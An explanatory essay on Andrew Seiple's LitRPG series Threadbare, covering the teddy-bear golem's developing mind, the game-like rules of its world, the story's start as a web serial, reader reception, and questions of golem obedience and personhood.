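# Threadbare by Andrew Seiple: a toy bear that grows into a mind

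## What is Threadbare, and was it first published online?

*Threadbare* is a series of six comic fantasy novels by Andrew Seiple, who had mostly written superhero fiction before he began it in 2017. Its hero is a teddy bear made by Caradon, an old man who lives in a cabin in the woods with an eleven-year-old girl, Celia. Caradon makes golems, objects brought to life by magic. An ordinary or "lesser" golem has fixed scores, obeys its creator and does not learn. Caradon tries to turn a twelve-inch toy bear into a greater golem, one that can think, and decides that he has failed. He plans to take the bear apart for its materials, but Celia finds it first and assumes it is a present, and he sees no harm in letting her keep it. But the experiment has worked, and the bear, whom Celia names Threadbare, can learn. He starts out knowing next to nothing, but soon decides that Celia is his little girl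 and that he has to look after her.

That is harder than it sounds because Caradon has enemies. Some of them are allied with demons and want his golem research to build an army. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, which gives the girl's name as Cecilia, the king himself is hunting her. The premise is cosy, but the plot involves a lot of killing. The audiobook publisher, Podium Entertainment, warns of profanity and violence on its page for the *Threadbare* series.

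### The rules of the world

The books are LitRPG, short for "literary role-playing game", a genre whose characters live by game rules, with levels, scores and skills shown in the text. The SF Encyclopedia's *Dinniman, Matt*, an entry on another writer in the genre, defines it as fiction that borrows plots and settings from computer role-playing games. In most of these stories, according to a 2020 introduction to the genre on MetaFilter, the main character comes from our world and lands in the game-like one. Seiple doesn't use that device. As the reader Narilka points out on Goodreads' *Stuff and Nonsense* page, no human player logs in. The characters were born or made in this world, and the rules apply to all of them.

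The rules are fairly new to them, though. About forty years before the first book, numbers began to appear in front of people, showing how strong or clever they were. At first people took this for a blessing. Then they found that their levels stopped rising at a certain point while the monsters' levels did not. This remained a serious problem until somebody discovered that certain professions could combine to unlock new ones. Nobody in the first book knows why the change happened. TV Tropes adds the joke that before the change, the world ran on the rules of pen-and-paper *Dungeons & Dragons*.

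*Afterword and Intermission*, the note that follows the first three books, gives the bear's full character sheet as it stands at the end of that story. The sheet lists ten attributes, which are numbered traits such as strength, intelligence or luck that rise with use. Each pair of attributes determines one of five pools of points. Threadbare's strength of 177 and constitution of 175 add up to his 352 hit points, and his intelligence of 303 and wisdom of 233 add up to his 536 points of sanity. Moxie is likewise the sum of charisma and willpower, and fortune the sum of perception and luck. Stamina is ten points higher than the sum of its two attributes, which may be a bonus or a slip.

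Characters spend points from these pools to use their skills, and can also lose points when attacked. Mend uses five sanity and instantly repairs a damaged construct. Growl uses ten moxie and damages the target's sanity. Sanity is therefore both what characters spend on most spells and a kind of mental health that an enemy can wear down.

Skills mostly come from jobs, which are classes such as Scout, Tailor or Necromancer, each with its own levels and skills. A character unlocks a job by doing the right things. Someone who cooks may be offered the Cook job, while Caradon's job of golemist, or golem-maker, comes only from combining Animator and Enchanter. Threadbare has room for eight adventuring jobs and four crafting jobs. No job goes past level 25, and when the story opens nobody can exchange one job for another, because that takes a Guild Master and nobody has become one.

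Caradon hesitates to teach Celia to cook because she might accept the cooking job when it is offered and permanently fill one of her job slots at age eleven. Threadbare knows none of this and accepts every job he is offered.

Characters learn all of this through system messages, lines of text that appear when a score rises or a choice comes up. The bear gains strength when he lifts something heavy, and the line "INT +1" appears when he works something out. Because intelligence is one of the scores, readers can follow the growth of his mind by number as well as by his actions. Seiple wrote the rules alongside the story. He says the core came together in a few days and he added the rest as he needed it.

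### From web serial to ebook

The afterword is also the best source on how the series began. The year before, Seiple had read a LitRPG novel that was better than he expected, and then another. By around November, he had a character and a story he could not stop thinking about. He put aside the superhero novel he was working on and "tried out the web serial format in a few different sites", posting the new novel online chapter by chapter as he wrote it. He wrote between 1,000 and 10,000 words a day, and by the time of the afterword the story had passed 300,000 words, enough for a trilogy.

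Seiple's afterword is undated, but he mentions in it that the first two ebooks and the first paperback are already on sale, and he expects the audiobooks in late spring or early summer. Open Library's catalogue record *Stuff & Nonsense* (2022) dates the Kindle edition of volume one to 21 December 2017, the paperback to 6 January 2018 and the audiobook to 5 June 2018. So he was writing in the first months of 2018, and "around November" means November 2017. TV Tropes also dates the start of the series to autumn 2017.

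That leaves about seven weeks between the idea and the first ebook, which is fast but well within the pace he describes, even allowing for time to edit. The third volume took up the last 120,000 words of the serial, so the first two were roughly 90,000 words each. Writing 90,000 words in fifty days takes 1,800 words a day. In *More Web Serials I Like*, a Call to Reason blogger who read the finished serial was also struck by how quickly he had completed it.

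The third volume of Threadbare was clearly online before readers could buy it, because Seiple addressed people who had just finished it online when he still had to edit the ebook. The first volume very likely appeared online first too, since Seiple says he started with the serial and TV Tropes also puts the serial before the sale of the books in online shops. This is a little less certain because there is no dated first chapter to compare with the ebook's date of 21 December 2017.

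It is less clear which website published the story first. The obvious candidate is Royal Road, where writers share their fiction for free, including, according to MetaFilter, a great deal of LitRPG. A notice in the text of *The final Shameless plug*, Seiple's farewell at the end of the sixth book, directs readers of stolen copies to Royal Road for the authentic version of *Threadbare*. A Goodreads reviewer, David U., also recalls first finding the story there.

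Both are good evidence that Royal Road hosted the serial, but they don't show that it began there. The farewell comes from the last volume, which came out more than four years after the first chapters. David U. wrote in June 2021 and does not say when he found the story.

There are also hints of a different host. The blogger at Call to Reason describes *Threadbare* as a story "posted on a forum", without naming the forum, and says its author wrote a piece of fan fiction about the well-known web serial *Worm*. Seiple calls the web serial a return to his roots, refers to the "story thread", a typical forum term, and mentions readers on "the other hosting sites". This evidence is inconclusive, since people use words like "forum" and "thread" loosely. It is well established that *Threadbare* ran as a web serial on several sites, including Royal Road at some point, but not which site posted the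 first chapter.

### The books and their readers

In the afterword, Seiple promised a sequel, spinoffs and a tabletop game, all of which eventually appeared. The game, *Generica Offline*, is named after the setting, Generica. There are now twelve novels in four trilogies. The years below come from the *Andrew Seiple* page on the bibliography site Fantastic Fiction.

| Trilogy | Books, in order |
|---|---|
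| *Threadbare*, volumes 1 to 3 | *Stuff and Nonsense* (2017); *Sew You Want to Be a Hero* (2018); *The Right to Arm Bears* (2018) |
| *Small Medium* | *Big Trouble* (2018); *At Large* (2019); *Well Done* (2019) |
| *Blasphemy Online* | *Dragon Hack* (2019); *Occult Place to Die* (2020); *Dragon Drop* (2021) |
| *Threadbare*, volumes 4 to 6 | *Friends With Bunny Feets* (2021); *The Phantom of the Lop Ear* (2021); *An End to All Tails* (2022) |

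Dates in online shops can differ. For example, Apple Books' *Small Medium 1* page dates volume four of *Threadbare* to 2024, three years after volume five, presumably because the date is for a later edition.

The *Small Medium* books are set in another part of the same world and follow Chase Barrymore, a young woman from a short, stout and cautious people called halvens. The bear does not appear in the first book, as the review *Small Medium* (2018) notes, but the job system is the same. *Blasphemy Online* is set before the change and does have players. Its hero is a thirteen-year-old boy named Rich, and the trilogy explains where the game world came from and introduces two artificial intelligences that matter later. A reader who wants only the bear can go straight from volume three to volume four, which opens three years after the war that ends the first trilogy. Some characters from *Small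 Medium* return in the last three *Threadbare* books.

Most of the writing about the series comes from readers, in reviews, blogs and a fan wiki, and scholarly studies, if any exist, are hard to find. The closest it has come to official recognition is for the audiobook, whose narrator, Tim Gerard Reynolds, was a finalist for Best Male Narrator in the Audio Publishers Association's *2019 Audie Awards*. He lost to Edoardo Ballerini, who read *Watchers* by Dean Koontz. The recording may well have won over people who would have given up on the print version. One Goodreads reviewer, Miche, found the constant scores distracting in print, switched to the audiobook after a couple of chapters, and found it worked much better.

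On 30 March 2026, the first volume averaged about 4.3 stars from 3,168 ratings on Goodreads: 1,608 of five stars, 1,053 of four, 387 of three, 82 of two and 38 of one. That is a high score, though people who choose a LitRPG novel about a teddy bear probably already like the idea.

Reviewers mostly praise the bear, the cat Pulsivar, and the jokes. The Fantasy Inn's *Threadbare Volume 1* (2018) singles out how the bear's understanding grows with his scores, which its reviewer had not seen before. Another reader, on Goodreads, liked that Threadbare makes endearingly bad choices about his powers, in a genre where heroes usually plan theirs carefully, but felt that the plot lacked any real emotional or ethical struggle.

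The negative reviews are more specific. Tawfek, who took a long break halfway through, thought that eight adventuring jobs were too many for the bear's progress to mean much, and that the ending had far too much family drama for a light book. Fate's Lady called the plot half-baked and, more seriously, objected that the orcs seemed to be in the story only to serve as a barbarian slave class, which the reviewer saw as racism.

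## How does the bear become a mind?

Threadbare's growth depends on Gift of Sapience, a skill he has from the start but cannot read for about five years. Seiple prints its description in his afterword: "you now have all the attributes and can think and learn ..." According to *Behind the Scenes Interlude I*, notes that Seiple posted between chapters, the skill also gives Threadbare eight adventuring slots and four crafting slots, one more of each than a human has.

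Lesser golems lack this skill and some of the attributes. A greater golem has all ten attributes, can raise them, and can take jobs as people do.

### The price, and Caradon's mistake

Making a sapient toy takes three spells, which use 400 points of sanity in total. The first uses 100 points, a crystal and a dose of magical ingredients to prepare the toy's body, or shell. The second uses 50 points to bring the shell to life as a lesser golem. The third, Greater Golem Upgrade, uses 250 points to make the golem sapient and requires a golemist of level 25, the maximum at the time.

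The upgrade takes the same number of points for any body, and fewer than the 350 needed for a shell made of armour. In *Getting Your Bearings 1*, an early chapter of the second volume, Threadbare times his own recovery and regains one point of sanity in about ten minutes. At that rate, recovering 400 points would take nearly three days.

Caradon goes to all this trouble and thinks he has wasted it. According to TV Tropes, he wanted a powerful, intelligent golem and didn't realise what greater golems were. He expected it to be intelligent from the start. The Fantasy Inn's reviewer says the bear begins at level 1, with very little intelligence and no understanding of human speech.

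On its first day, a greater golem may well seem stupider than a lesser one. The spell makes a lesser golem obey orders from the moment it wakes, while Threadbare, a greater golem, has to learn what words are before he can act on any. Only his ability to learn sets him apart, and nobody can see that by watching him for a few minutes.

Threadbare started out with only an eleven-year-old girl and a hostile cat, but by the fourth novel golem-makers know that new golems need more care. In that novel's chapter *Awakening*, Threadbare runs a place where newly sapient golems are cared for like infants. A midwife blesses each one to raise its luck, because greater golems start with so little that they keep running into disasters. The place also has a schoolteacher and a padded playroom where the young golems chase one another with chalk.

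### Legs, bathwater and the cat

When he is a couple of hours old, the bear is amazed to find that "hey, you could bend your legs when you walked!" The Fantasy Inn's reviewer quotes this passage, in which the line "INT +1" comes next. The point goes to intelligence rather than agility because he now has a better idea of what legs can do.

He has more trouble with cause and effect. A Goodreads reviewer recounts that, early on, the cat Pulsivar knocks over some shelves, which land on other toy golems. Threadbare goes to help one of them and accidentally rips it in half. He can already tell that another toy needs help, but he doesn't know what pulling does to cloth. Pulsivar sees this and, not knowing that Threadbare meant to help, decides the bear is a murderer. They start out as enemies, but Threadbare later befriends him.

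An authorised excerpt on the ebook site StoryBundle shows his mind a little later, when Celia decides he needs a bath. He has no word for water but has evidently come across tears, so the narrator calls it "stuff like tears". The table pairs what happens next with the messages that appear.

| Event | System message |
|---|---|
| Water from the pump knocks him over. He panics and tries to haul himself out of the tub. | He unlocks the Climb skill, at level 1. |
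| Celia throws him back in, scrubs him, wrings him out and brushes his fur. | None |
| She pegs him to a washing line and leaves. Pulsivar jumps on him, a hook rips out of the wall, and both of them fall down the cellar stairs. | Red numbers show the damage, 6 for the cat and 2 for the bear. His constitution rises by one, his Toughness skill reaches level 2, and he gains two maximum hit points. |
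| He stands up, spreads his arms and tries to growl at the cat, but has no mouth. | None |

Each message closely matches its event. The bear gets Climb for climbing and becomes tougher after surviving a fall. But his intelligence score doesn't rise during the scene, although he is thinking for most of it. He stops fighting the bath because Celia keeps insisting, and he pokes the bubbles to see what they do. On the washing line, he hears her voice outside the door and hopes for rescue. In the cellar, he remembers that this cat has run away from him before and reckons that he is stronger now.

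Threadbare hasn't learned the urge to growl. The narrator says that "alien instincts" flood him, and they probably come from his job as a bear. According to TV Tropes, every toy golem gets a second racial job from the kind of doll it was, and Toughness, which has just gone up, is a bear skill. *Awakening* has a clearer case in a golem built like a mouse, who is nervous most of the time even though she has no glands to produce adrenaline. The narrator attributes this to her Mouse job. So a job can change how a golem feels as well as what it can do, which makes it more worrying that Threadbare takes so many of them blindly.

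### Saying yes to everything

Each job offer is a yes-or-no question. Threadbare can't read it, and he has no mouth to ask anyone what it means. But as Arun (2023) explains in *Stuff and Nonsense (Threadbare) by Andrew Seiple*, the bear has noticed that Celia seems happy when he nods at her questions, and that text hanging in front of him disappears when he thinks "yes".

Answering "yes" clears the text the bear sees, but he doesn't know that the text is a question or that "no" would also clear it. He therefore accepts every job as soon as it is offered. By the time he can read, all eight of his adventuring slots are full, and his jobs include Ruler, Necromancer and Model.

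The bear's answer counts under the rules of this world, but it's hard to call it consent. Someone who signs a contract in a language they can't read, just to make the salesman leave, hasn't agreed to its terms.

Caradon understands the danger, which is why he is wary of letting Celia near the cooking job. Her character sheet in *Behind the Scenes Interlude I* shows how carefully she has been raised. At eleven, she has used two of her seven adventuring slots, for Animator and Scout, and none of her three crafting slots. Caradon fails to protect the bear in the same way because he doesn't realize it has a mind.

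Seiple mostly treats this as comedy, but the story would be much sadder if Threadbare's jobs didn't happen to work well together. The jobs are also less permanent than Caradon feared. By the end of the third volume, Threadbare has stored his Scout job in a guild's registry and become a Shaman instead.

### Reading and a voice

The bear learns to speak gradually and to read much later. At the end of the first volume he is alone, after being trapped for years in the cellar of Caradon's ruined house. In the chapter *The Bear Necessities* he goes through his status screen for the first time and works out, by trial and error, that each box of text describes one thing. Then he looks up the jobs he has been agreeing to.

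He takes it calmly. He notices that half of his jobs involve minions, and finds Model much more useful than he expected. He also learns that one of his skills automatically heals anyone he hugs, which is why he once healed a creature called the Basement Cat. He fiddles with the screen until he finds how to turn the automatic part off, so he can now decide when to use the skill.

Threadbare needs a voice for most of his other skills, because characters generally have to say a skill's name to use it. For most of the first volume, he can use only his bear skills, which work without speech. The blurb for the second volume, on Podium Entertainment's *Sew You Want to Be a Hero* page, advertises that he now has a voice and can use all the skills that were out of reach. *Awakening* explains that he draws in air through his muzzle and passes it over vocal cords he built from waxed thread. TV Tropes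 adds that some later enemies damage his voice box to stop him from giving commands.

In *Getting Your Bearings 1*, one of the first things he does with the voice is cast Speak with Dead and call Caradon's name. Caradon, whom the narrator calls "essentially his father", has been dead for five years, and the two never spoke to each other. Nobody answers. The scene is sad, and it works because Seiple doesn't dwell on it. The bear notices that the skill hasn't gone up, guesses that it improves only if a dead person talks back, and moves on to the next problem.

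Later in the same chapter he grills some fish and gets an offer to become a Cook, the same job Caradon worried about for Celia. This time he can read the question. He has room for the job, since he has filled only two of his four crafting slots, but he never needs to eat and decides being a Cook would be silly. He thinks "no", and the words go away.

### What the scores measure

Seiple published several character sheets, so readers can compare minds by number. Missus Fluffbear, in the first row, is another greater toy golem, who was trapped in the cellar with Threadbare. Her sheet comes from a bonus post called *A Bear has a Sheet too, of course*. The job counts include racial jobs such as Human and Bear.

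| Character | Age | Jobs | Intelligence | Sanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missus Fluffbear | 5 | 4 | 27 | 67 |
| Celia | 11 | 3 | 82 | 125 |
| Threadbare, end of volume 3 | 5 | 13 | 303 | 536 |
| Threadbare, start of volume 4 | 8 | 13 | 367 | 851 |

Seiple calls Celia "pretty smart for an 11 year old", so her score of 82 is good for a child. Missus Fluffbear has a third of that. Threadbare, who is also five years old and the same kind of golem, has eleven times Missus Fluffbear's score. Her sheet is from an earlier point in the story, which explains some of the gap, but age alone clearly doesn't make a golem clever. The two bears spent years in the same cellar. Unlike her, Threadbare has had a long run of adventures and has eight adventuring jobs, each of which adds points as its level rises.

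That matters when asking whether a rising score explains the bear's understanding or only records it. In the scene with the legs, the score can only record it, as a pencil mark on a door frame records a child's growth, because the bear has already had the idea when the point appears.

He gains other points without having an idea first. Every level of Animator adds three points of intelligence, so his sixteen levels could account for up to 48 of the 303. A level of Bear adds three points of wisdom, even if he earned it by fighting. These points seem to change how he thinks. When he gets through all those job descriptions in *The Bear Necessities*, the narrator credits his "newly-sharpened intelligence". So the points explain part of his later growth. Working things out and winning fights raise his scores, and higher scores make the next thing easier to work out.

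The books follow how the bear's mind grows, but they don't explain how it began. Some mind had to be there already to notice that legs bend, even when the score was close to zero. Seiple relies on Gift of Sapience, which is magic, to provide it, and that seems fair enough in a comic fantasy.

Threadbare also uses his scores to check whether his ideas are right. In *Getting Your Bearings 1* he guesses that skills take more practice as they rise, sees "INT +1", and concludes that he was right. Earlier in the chapter he has what he thinks is another good idea and waits for a point, but none comes. His scores are now so high that an ordinary good idea no longer earns one, and he sighs that he can't "use them as a guide to figure out what to do". From then on he has to judge his ideas for himself. By *Awakening* he is used to this. He decides not to correct a man who has just been told off, because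 it would be cruel, and is pleasantly surprised when he gains a point of charisma afterwards. Seiple's cleverest use of the numbers is to show the bear growing up by making them appear less often.

A crafter's intelligence may also limit how intelligent a golem can become. The description of greater golems mentions their ability to take jobs and then calls them "limited in that aspect only by the intelligence of their crafter". If this means that no golem can become cleverer than its maker, Caradon's intelligence must have been at least 367, more than four times Celia's. That is possible for an old master golemist, but none of these sheets is his. However, "in that aspect" seems to refer only to the jobs that a golem can learn. This narrower reading also fits better with the same description's later statement that a greater golem's potential is "theoretically astronomical".

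### Readers on the numbers

Readers who like the game notifications tend to like them for what they leave out. Arun points out that a few lines reporting increased strength and a new level in Climb are enough to show how hard the bear struggled to get up something. Tomasino, in *Review of 'Threadbare' on 'Goodreads'*, gave the book only three stars and doesn't much care for the genre, but found that the teddy bear's point of view made up for the long notifications. Another Goodreads reviewer loved watching a "non-thinking being" become a sentient one, and thought the scores were most frequent in the first 15 per cent of the book and less frequent after that.

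Other readers could not stand the game messages. Jeremy Maddux, a lifelong player of role-playing games, pasted a long run of them into his Goodreads review to show what had kept breaking his concentration. He has a point about that passage. It has three messages for the Forage skill alone, and readers learn much less about the bear from them than from the single point he gets for bending his legs. The messages work best when each discovery brings one number, but Seiple often prints a dozen at once.

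The complaint about power is harder to answer. Tawfek, who thought eight adventuring jobs were too many, added that the bear is weak in the first book only because everyone else has had years more practice. The later sheets support this: by the age of five, Threadbare has several times the intelligence of a bright child. Another Goodreads reader had liked him for choosing his powers so badly, but later added that the second book spoils this at once with a whole chapter of Threadbare "optimizing his build". Seiple could hardly have avoided this. The bear chose badly because he couldn't read, and it would be strange if he didn't plan once he could.

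## Must a golem obey its maker?

A lesser golem must obey its maker because Golem Animus, the permanent spell that brings it to life, makes it follow its creator's orders "to the best of its ability." The rules don't make clear whether a greater golem must still obey, since Seiple's one-line description of the spell that makes a golem sapient doesn't mention orders.

### The skills that control golems

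Golemists can control golems in several other ways, and necromancers and rulers have similar skills for controlling the dead and sworn subjects, respectively. The table summarises the main skills listed in Seiple's afterword.

| Skill | Works on | Effect | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golem Animus | A prepared golem body | Creates a lesser golem that obeys its creator | None given |
| Command Golem | A golem outside any party | The golem follows one order | The golem may resist; one minute per level |
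| Program Golem | Golems under the caster's control | They follow conditional instructions until these change | A low skill level allows only a few simple instructions |
| Invite Golem | A golem outside its creator's party | The golem joins the caster's party | Automatic for the caster's own creations; others may resist |
| Command the Dead | One undead creature | The creature follows an order | The creature may resist; one minute per level |
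| Invite Undead | One undead creature | The creature joins the caster's party | Intelligent undead may always refuse |
| Swear Fealty | Anyone willing | The person becomes a ruler's subject | Voluntary |
| Simple Decree | Sworn subjects | Those who disobey lose moxie | Twelve words, one decree at a time, no orders to self-harm |

Command Golem uses 20 points of sanity, and at the end of the third volume one of Threadbare's orders would last about 25 minutes, long enough to turn an enemy's golem against its owner in a fight. A golemist who wants a permanent guard needs Program Golem, which uses 50 points. Its instructions are conditional, so a golem could stand by a door and ring a bell only when a stranger came in.

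A golem in a friend's party is safe from Command Golem, so it has good reason to join one. However, its maker can use Invite Golem to pull it into his own party, apparently without its agreement. How much that matters depends on whether the golem can think. In *Getting Your Bearings 1*, Threadbare animates a pair of scissors, invites them into his party and can then direct them by thought, though they have no legs and only squirm. Living members of his party, such as the cat Pulsivar, keep their own will and argue with him.

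Unlike greater golems, intelligent undead have an explicit right to refuse an invitation. Seiple may have had lesser golems in mind, since the kingdom has only three greater golems at this stage, according to TV Tropes. The right also protects undead less than it seems to, because a necromancer who is refused can still try Command the Dead, which has no exception for the intelligent.

Rulers have the mildest powers. Subjects choose to swear fealty, which uses five moxie. A subject who disobeys a decree loses moxie, but loses less with plenty of "cool", the defence against that kind of damage. Rulers also can't order people to harm themselves, a limit that the golem skills lack.

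### Does sapience free a golem?

Threadbare isn't much of a test of whether a golem must obey its maker, because he and Caradon never spoke to each other and he had no order to refuse. His Magic Resistance skill gives him a chance of blocking hostile spells and would presumably help against a stranger's Command Golem. But all golems resist magic to some degree, so his resistance doesn't come from being sapient.

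Emmet, a large armour golem meant to guard Caradon's family, is a better test of whether golems must obey. He becomes a greater golem at the end of the first volume. By the time Threadbare meets him again, according to TV Tropes, he is under the control of King Melos, Celia's father and Caradon's son-in-law. Emmet has the jobs of Juggernaut, Knight and Berserker, and long training in dungeons has made him enormously strong. He still obeys Melos's order to stay silent and pass for an ordinary golem, so a sapient golem can keep following orders, even from someone who didn't make him.

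The older order to protect the family still stands, though. Melos never cancels it because he believes Celia is the only family member left, and he wants her protected too. He doesn't know that Threadbare joined the list of family members early in the first volume. Being on that list lets the bear approach Emmet and talk him into helping.

The wiki treats Emmet as a "literal genie", one who follows a wish's exact wording. That explains why Emmet would listen to Threadbare, but not why he would change his mind. A lesser golem with the same order would have shielded the bear from harm, and nothing anyone said would have persuaded it. The wiki also doesn't explain how Melos enforced his own orders. A golemist might have programmed Emmet, which would mean that a maker's tools still work on a sapient golem. Or Emmet might have decided that keeping quiet was the best way to stay near Celia, which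 would mean that he was choosing all along.

The same doubt comes up with Reason, the giant suit of mechanical armour that Celia wears as an adult. She and Threadbare turn it into a golem and make it sapient. In *Multiple Reasons for Trouble*, a chapter from the later books, Threadbare fights copies of Reason in a dungeon. He concludes that somebody must have managed "to control or fool" her into stepping into one of the pillars that supply the dungeon with monsters. He can't tell which, and the difference matters because anyone with a mind can be fooled, but if an enemy took control of her, then being sapient didn't protect her from it.

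Missus Fluffbear, the other toy golem Caradon made, is much freer. She becomes a knight, a cleric and then a paladin, and has firm views about evil. When the group arrives in a town run by cultists, her friend Garon chooses his words carefully because he is afraid she will jump off the cart and attack people. He wouldn't need to do this if she simply did as she was told.

A greater golem can therefore have its own aims and act on them, but others can probably still bind it. The same is true of humans in these books. TV Tropes notes that many jobs come with powers of mind control, and that some victims know what is happening to them. It is unclear whether a greater golem's maker has a hold over it that nobody has over a human.

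### Why does Threadbare serve Celia?

Nobody orders Threadbare to look after Celia, yet he spends most of the first three volumes doing so. The simplest explanation is that he was built for it. In the afterword, Seiple describes toy golems as "the protectors of children everywhere". Their skills include the healing hug and Bodyguard, which lets a golem throw itself in front of attacks on a companion within two yards. Toy golems also gain experience by "doing adorable things", so a bear grows stronger by delighting a child. Jobs can shape feelings in this world, as the nervous mouse golem shows, and a job about protecting children could well make a golem want to protect one.

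This explains why he might care for some child, but not why he cares so much about Celia. He can be adorable in front of anybody and gain the same experience. Missus Fluffbear has the same racial job and ends up devoted to fighting evil and to her pet cougar. Celia is also no longer a child when he sets out to find her in the second volume. She must be about sixteen by then, and he is no less attached to her.

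The other explanation is that his loyalty grew out of their life together. The Fantasy Inn's reviewer attributes it to a string of early misunderstandings, which also make an enemy of the cat. By the second volume, those misunderstandings no longer fully explain it. In *Getting Your Bearings 1*, Threadbare finds some spilled laundry soap in the ruins of the house and tucks it into his apron because it smells of the days when Celia and Caradon did the washing. Later he sits down on the mountainside and sobs, without tears because his eyes are buttons. He has sworn to get his whole family back, including the cat and the other bear. None of his skills reward him for doing any of this, and he no longer has a maker to please.

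Magic may also have helped Celia take to Threadbare, because his Adorable skill improves the attitude of anyone who fails to resist it. Seiple uses the skill for comedy, but it may have given the golem some influence over the girl from the start.

While she and Threadbare are apart, Celia grows into a soldier and a princess. The second volume's blurb on AbeBooks includes the question of whether she will "even have a use for her old teddy bear". According to TV Tropes, she comes to believe that she must put aside childish things, and Threadbare, "as one of those childish things, disagrees". His disagreement is good evidence that he isn't merely obedient, because an obedient toy would let her put it aside. It is weaker evidence that he chose his loyalty, because a golem with a built-in urge to protect her would refuse just as firmly.

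Threadbare's doubts about what he does for Celia are more convincing. In *A Small Giant Problem 1*, a chapter of the third volume, he helps kill a giant guarding a corridor. He remembers that this would once have bothered him, and then it does, because the guard is a sort of person, like his little girl "just on a bigger scale". He tells himself that dungeon monsters come back to life, but then thinks of his friend Madeline, who was a dungeon monster. He decides that Celia needs this to save her kingdom, and he looks forward to returning to tea parties.

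If Threadbare were acting on a built-in command, he wouldn't need to talk himself into it. His job probably pushed him towards looking after a child, and his years with Celia, and then without her, led him to love her. People come to love their children in roughly the same way, and we don't usually call that obedience. But his love isn't always good for him. In the scene, a gentle bear sets aside a sound moral objection because of what Celia needs.

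### The bear as maker and ruler

Threadbare eventually gains Caradon's powers. According to TV Tropes, Caradon passed his jobs on to the bear when Melos murdered him. By the third volume, Threadbare is a golemist and a ruler, with an army of teddy bears who nearly worship him.

Most of these soldiers can't be newly made, because he has barely used the spell that creates new minds. They seem to be dead people whose souls he put in toy bodies, many of them former cultists from the town of Outsmouth. One of them, Marva, works as Celia's double and calls him "lord" and "King Dreadbear".

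In *A Small Giant Problem 1*, an enemy has carried Marva off, and Threadbare has just learned Call Golem, which teleports one of his golems to his side. He checks with Celia, then brings Marva back. Marva is delighted, and Celia apologises for having put her in danger. Threadbare uses the skill kindly, but it works without Marva's consent, even though she used to be human. For this spell at least, she counts as one of his golems. If she also counts as an intelligent undead, she may refuse Invite Undead, but Invite Golem would pull her into her maker's party anyway. Seiple doesn't say which rule would take precedence.

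Threadbare doesn't behave much like a king. Before that expedition he gives his friends a King's Quest, a task that a ruler's subjects may accept for a reward. He wants the quest too, so he swears fealty to Garon, one of his own followers, who passes the quest back to him. They do it mainly to see whether it will work.

Threadbare also accepts being told no. Later in the chapter, the cat Pulsivar loses one of his Nine Lives in a fight, and the others want to put him in a magical pack until the danger is over. Pulsivar refuses. Zuula, a shaman who can speak with animals, reports that he would "rather die fighting for family" than hide. Threadbare badly wants him to live, but the group gives way.

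Threadbare's character sheets offer a rough check on how he leads, because skills rise with use, although more slowly as they get higher.

| Skill level | During volume 3 | End of volume 3 | Start of volume 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command the Dead | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Speak with Dead | 24 | 24 | 28 |
| Command Golem | 24 | 24 | 33 |
| Program Golem | 43 | 43 | 47 |
| Mend Golem | 41 | 66 | 72 |
| Greater Golem Upgrade | None | 2 | 36 |

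Between the first two sheets he gains ten levels as a golemist and mends a great deal, but his command and programming skills don't improve. He seems to fight the last part of the war without relying on them. Over the next three years he talks to the dead more but gets no better at commanding them. He does get better at commanding golems. These could all be lesser golems, who have no wishes to override, but the sheet doesn't show which golems he commanded. Seiple may also have forgotten to update a few lines.

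Threadbare's Greater Golem Upgrade skill rises the most, so by the fourth volume he has made many new minds. He has become careful about making them. *Awakening* opens with him animating a mercury golem. It has a luck score of ten, which he finds hopeful, and a skill called Toxic Touch, which worries him. He stops before the upgrade because "we'd be creating a person" who could safely hug only those immune to its poison. He suggests leaving the decision to a group he calls the "god squad". His colleague Graves agrees and points out that an unthinking golem won't get bored or suffer while it waits.

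Caradon never considered what life would be like for the bear he was trying to make. Threadbare can't ask the mercury golem whether it wants to be a person, because it would have to become one to answer, but he tries to consider the question on its behalf. In the chapter, he asks it only to hold still while he reads out its scores.

The young golems who already have minds live in the Rumpus Room, where they mainly have to play and go to school. They can't leave, because the doors need special keys. That seems reasonable for infants with terrible luck, if the doors open when they grow up. Sir Tane, a former knight who helps to train them, speaks of graduating classes and of the country's need for hard workers and warriors. The schoolteacher, Mrs Beemer, makes him say "students" instead of "warriors", but he immediately repeats that the country needs both workers and warriors. Threadbare considers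 correcting him too, but only for calling the country a kingdom, which it no longer is.

The Mousewife, the golem midwife who works with Threadbare, brings him a chair at the table but none for herself. He offers to sit if she pulls one up too. She protests that she is just a servant, and Graves fetches a chair for her. No spell makes her defer to them, and Threadbare clearly dislikes her deference. But she has somehow picked up the idea that golems serve, even in a place he runs. Nobody at the table asks what would happen if a young golem grew up and didn't want to be a worker or a warrior.

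## Who counts as a person in the series?

Threadbare was once less careful about other minds. Early in the second volume he sets out to rescue Missus Fluffbear from the raccants, raccoons that have evolved to be cleverer, and kills his way through their dungeon. According to TV Tropes, the raccants were her friends. They attacked him because they didn't realise he was friendly, and he made the same mistake about them.

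Raccants want humans to adopt them as pets. They have no idea how to make this happen, so they copy human habits and wear crude masks and signs to pass as cats, dogs or people. It doesn't work, and they keep getting killed. One Goodreads reviewer describes them as giant, territorial, mutated raccoons, which is probably how they look to most people who meet one.

*Getting Your Bearings 1* shows what Threadbare knows about the raccants before the rescue. He sees campfires in the distance and wonders whether there are people there. Then he smells raccants. Closer up, he finds patchwork tents, a fence of sharpened sticks, and at least a dozen raccants wearing wooden masks and carrying clubs. Creatures that pitch tents and send out patrols clearly have minds, and he already suspects they aren't "highly malicious". But he also believes they kidnapped Fluffbear, who can't yet talk to correct him.

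Caradon mistook Threadbare, a thinking bear, for a failed experiment. Threadbare made a different mistake with the raccants. He had good evidence that they could think, but their clubs and masks misled him about what they wanted. The masks were meant to make them look like somebody's pets.

According to TV Tropes, he confesses as soon as Fluffbear is old enough to understand and able to speak, and she forgives him because it was a terrible misunderstanding. He deserves credit for telling her when he could have hidden it, but his confession does nothing for the dead raccants. He also left their dungeon with a lion-tamer's whip, which Fluffbear used to make a wild cougar, Mopsy, her pet, giving the cougar the life the raccants had wanted.

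### The dead in made bodies

The dead count as people much more readily in the series. A necromancer can store a dead person's soul in a crystal called a soulstone, and a golemist can then give the soul a new body. People who come back this way are called doll haunters. Threadbare can do both jobs. He became a necromancer by accident after a tea party with a ghost.

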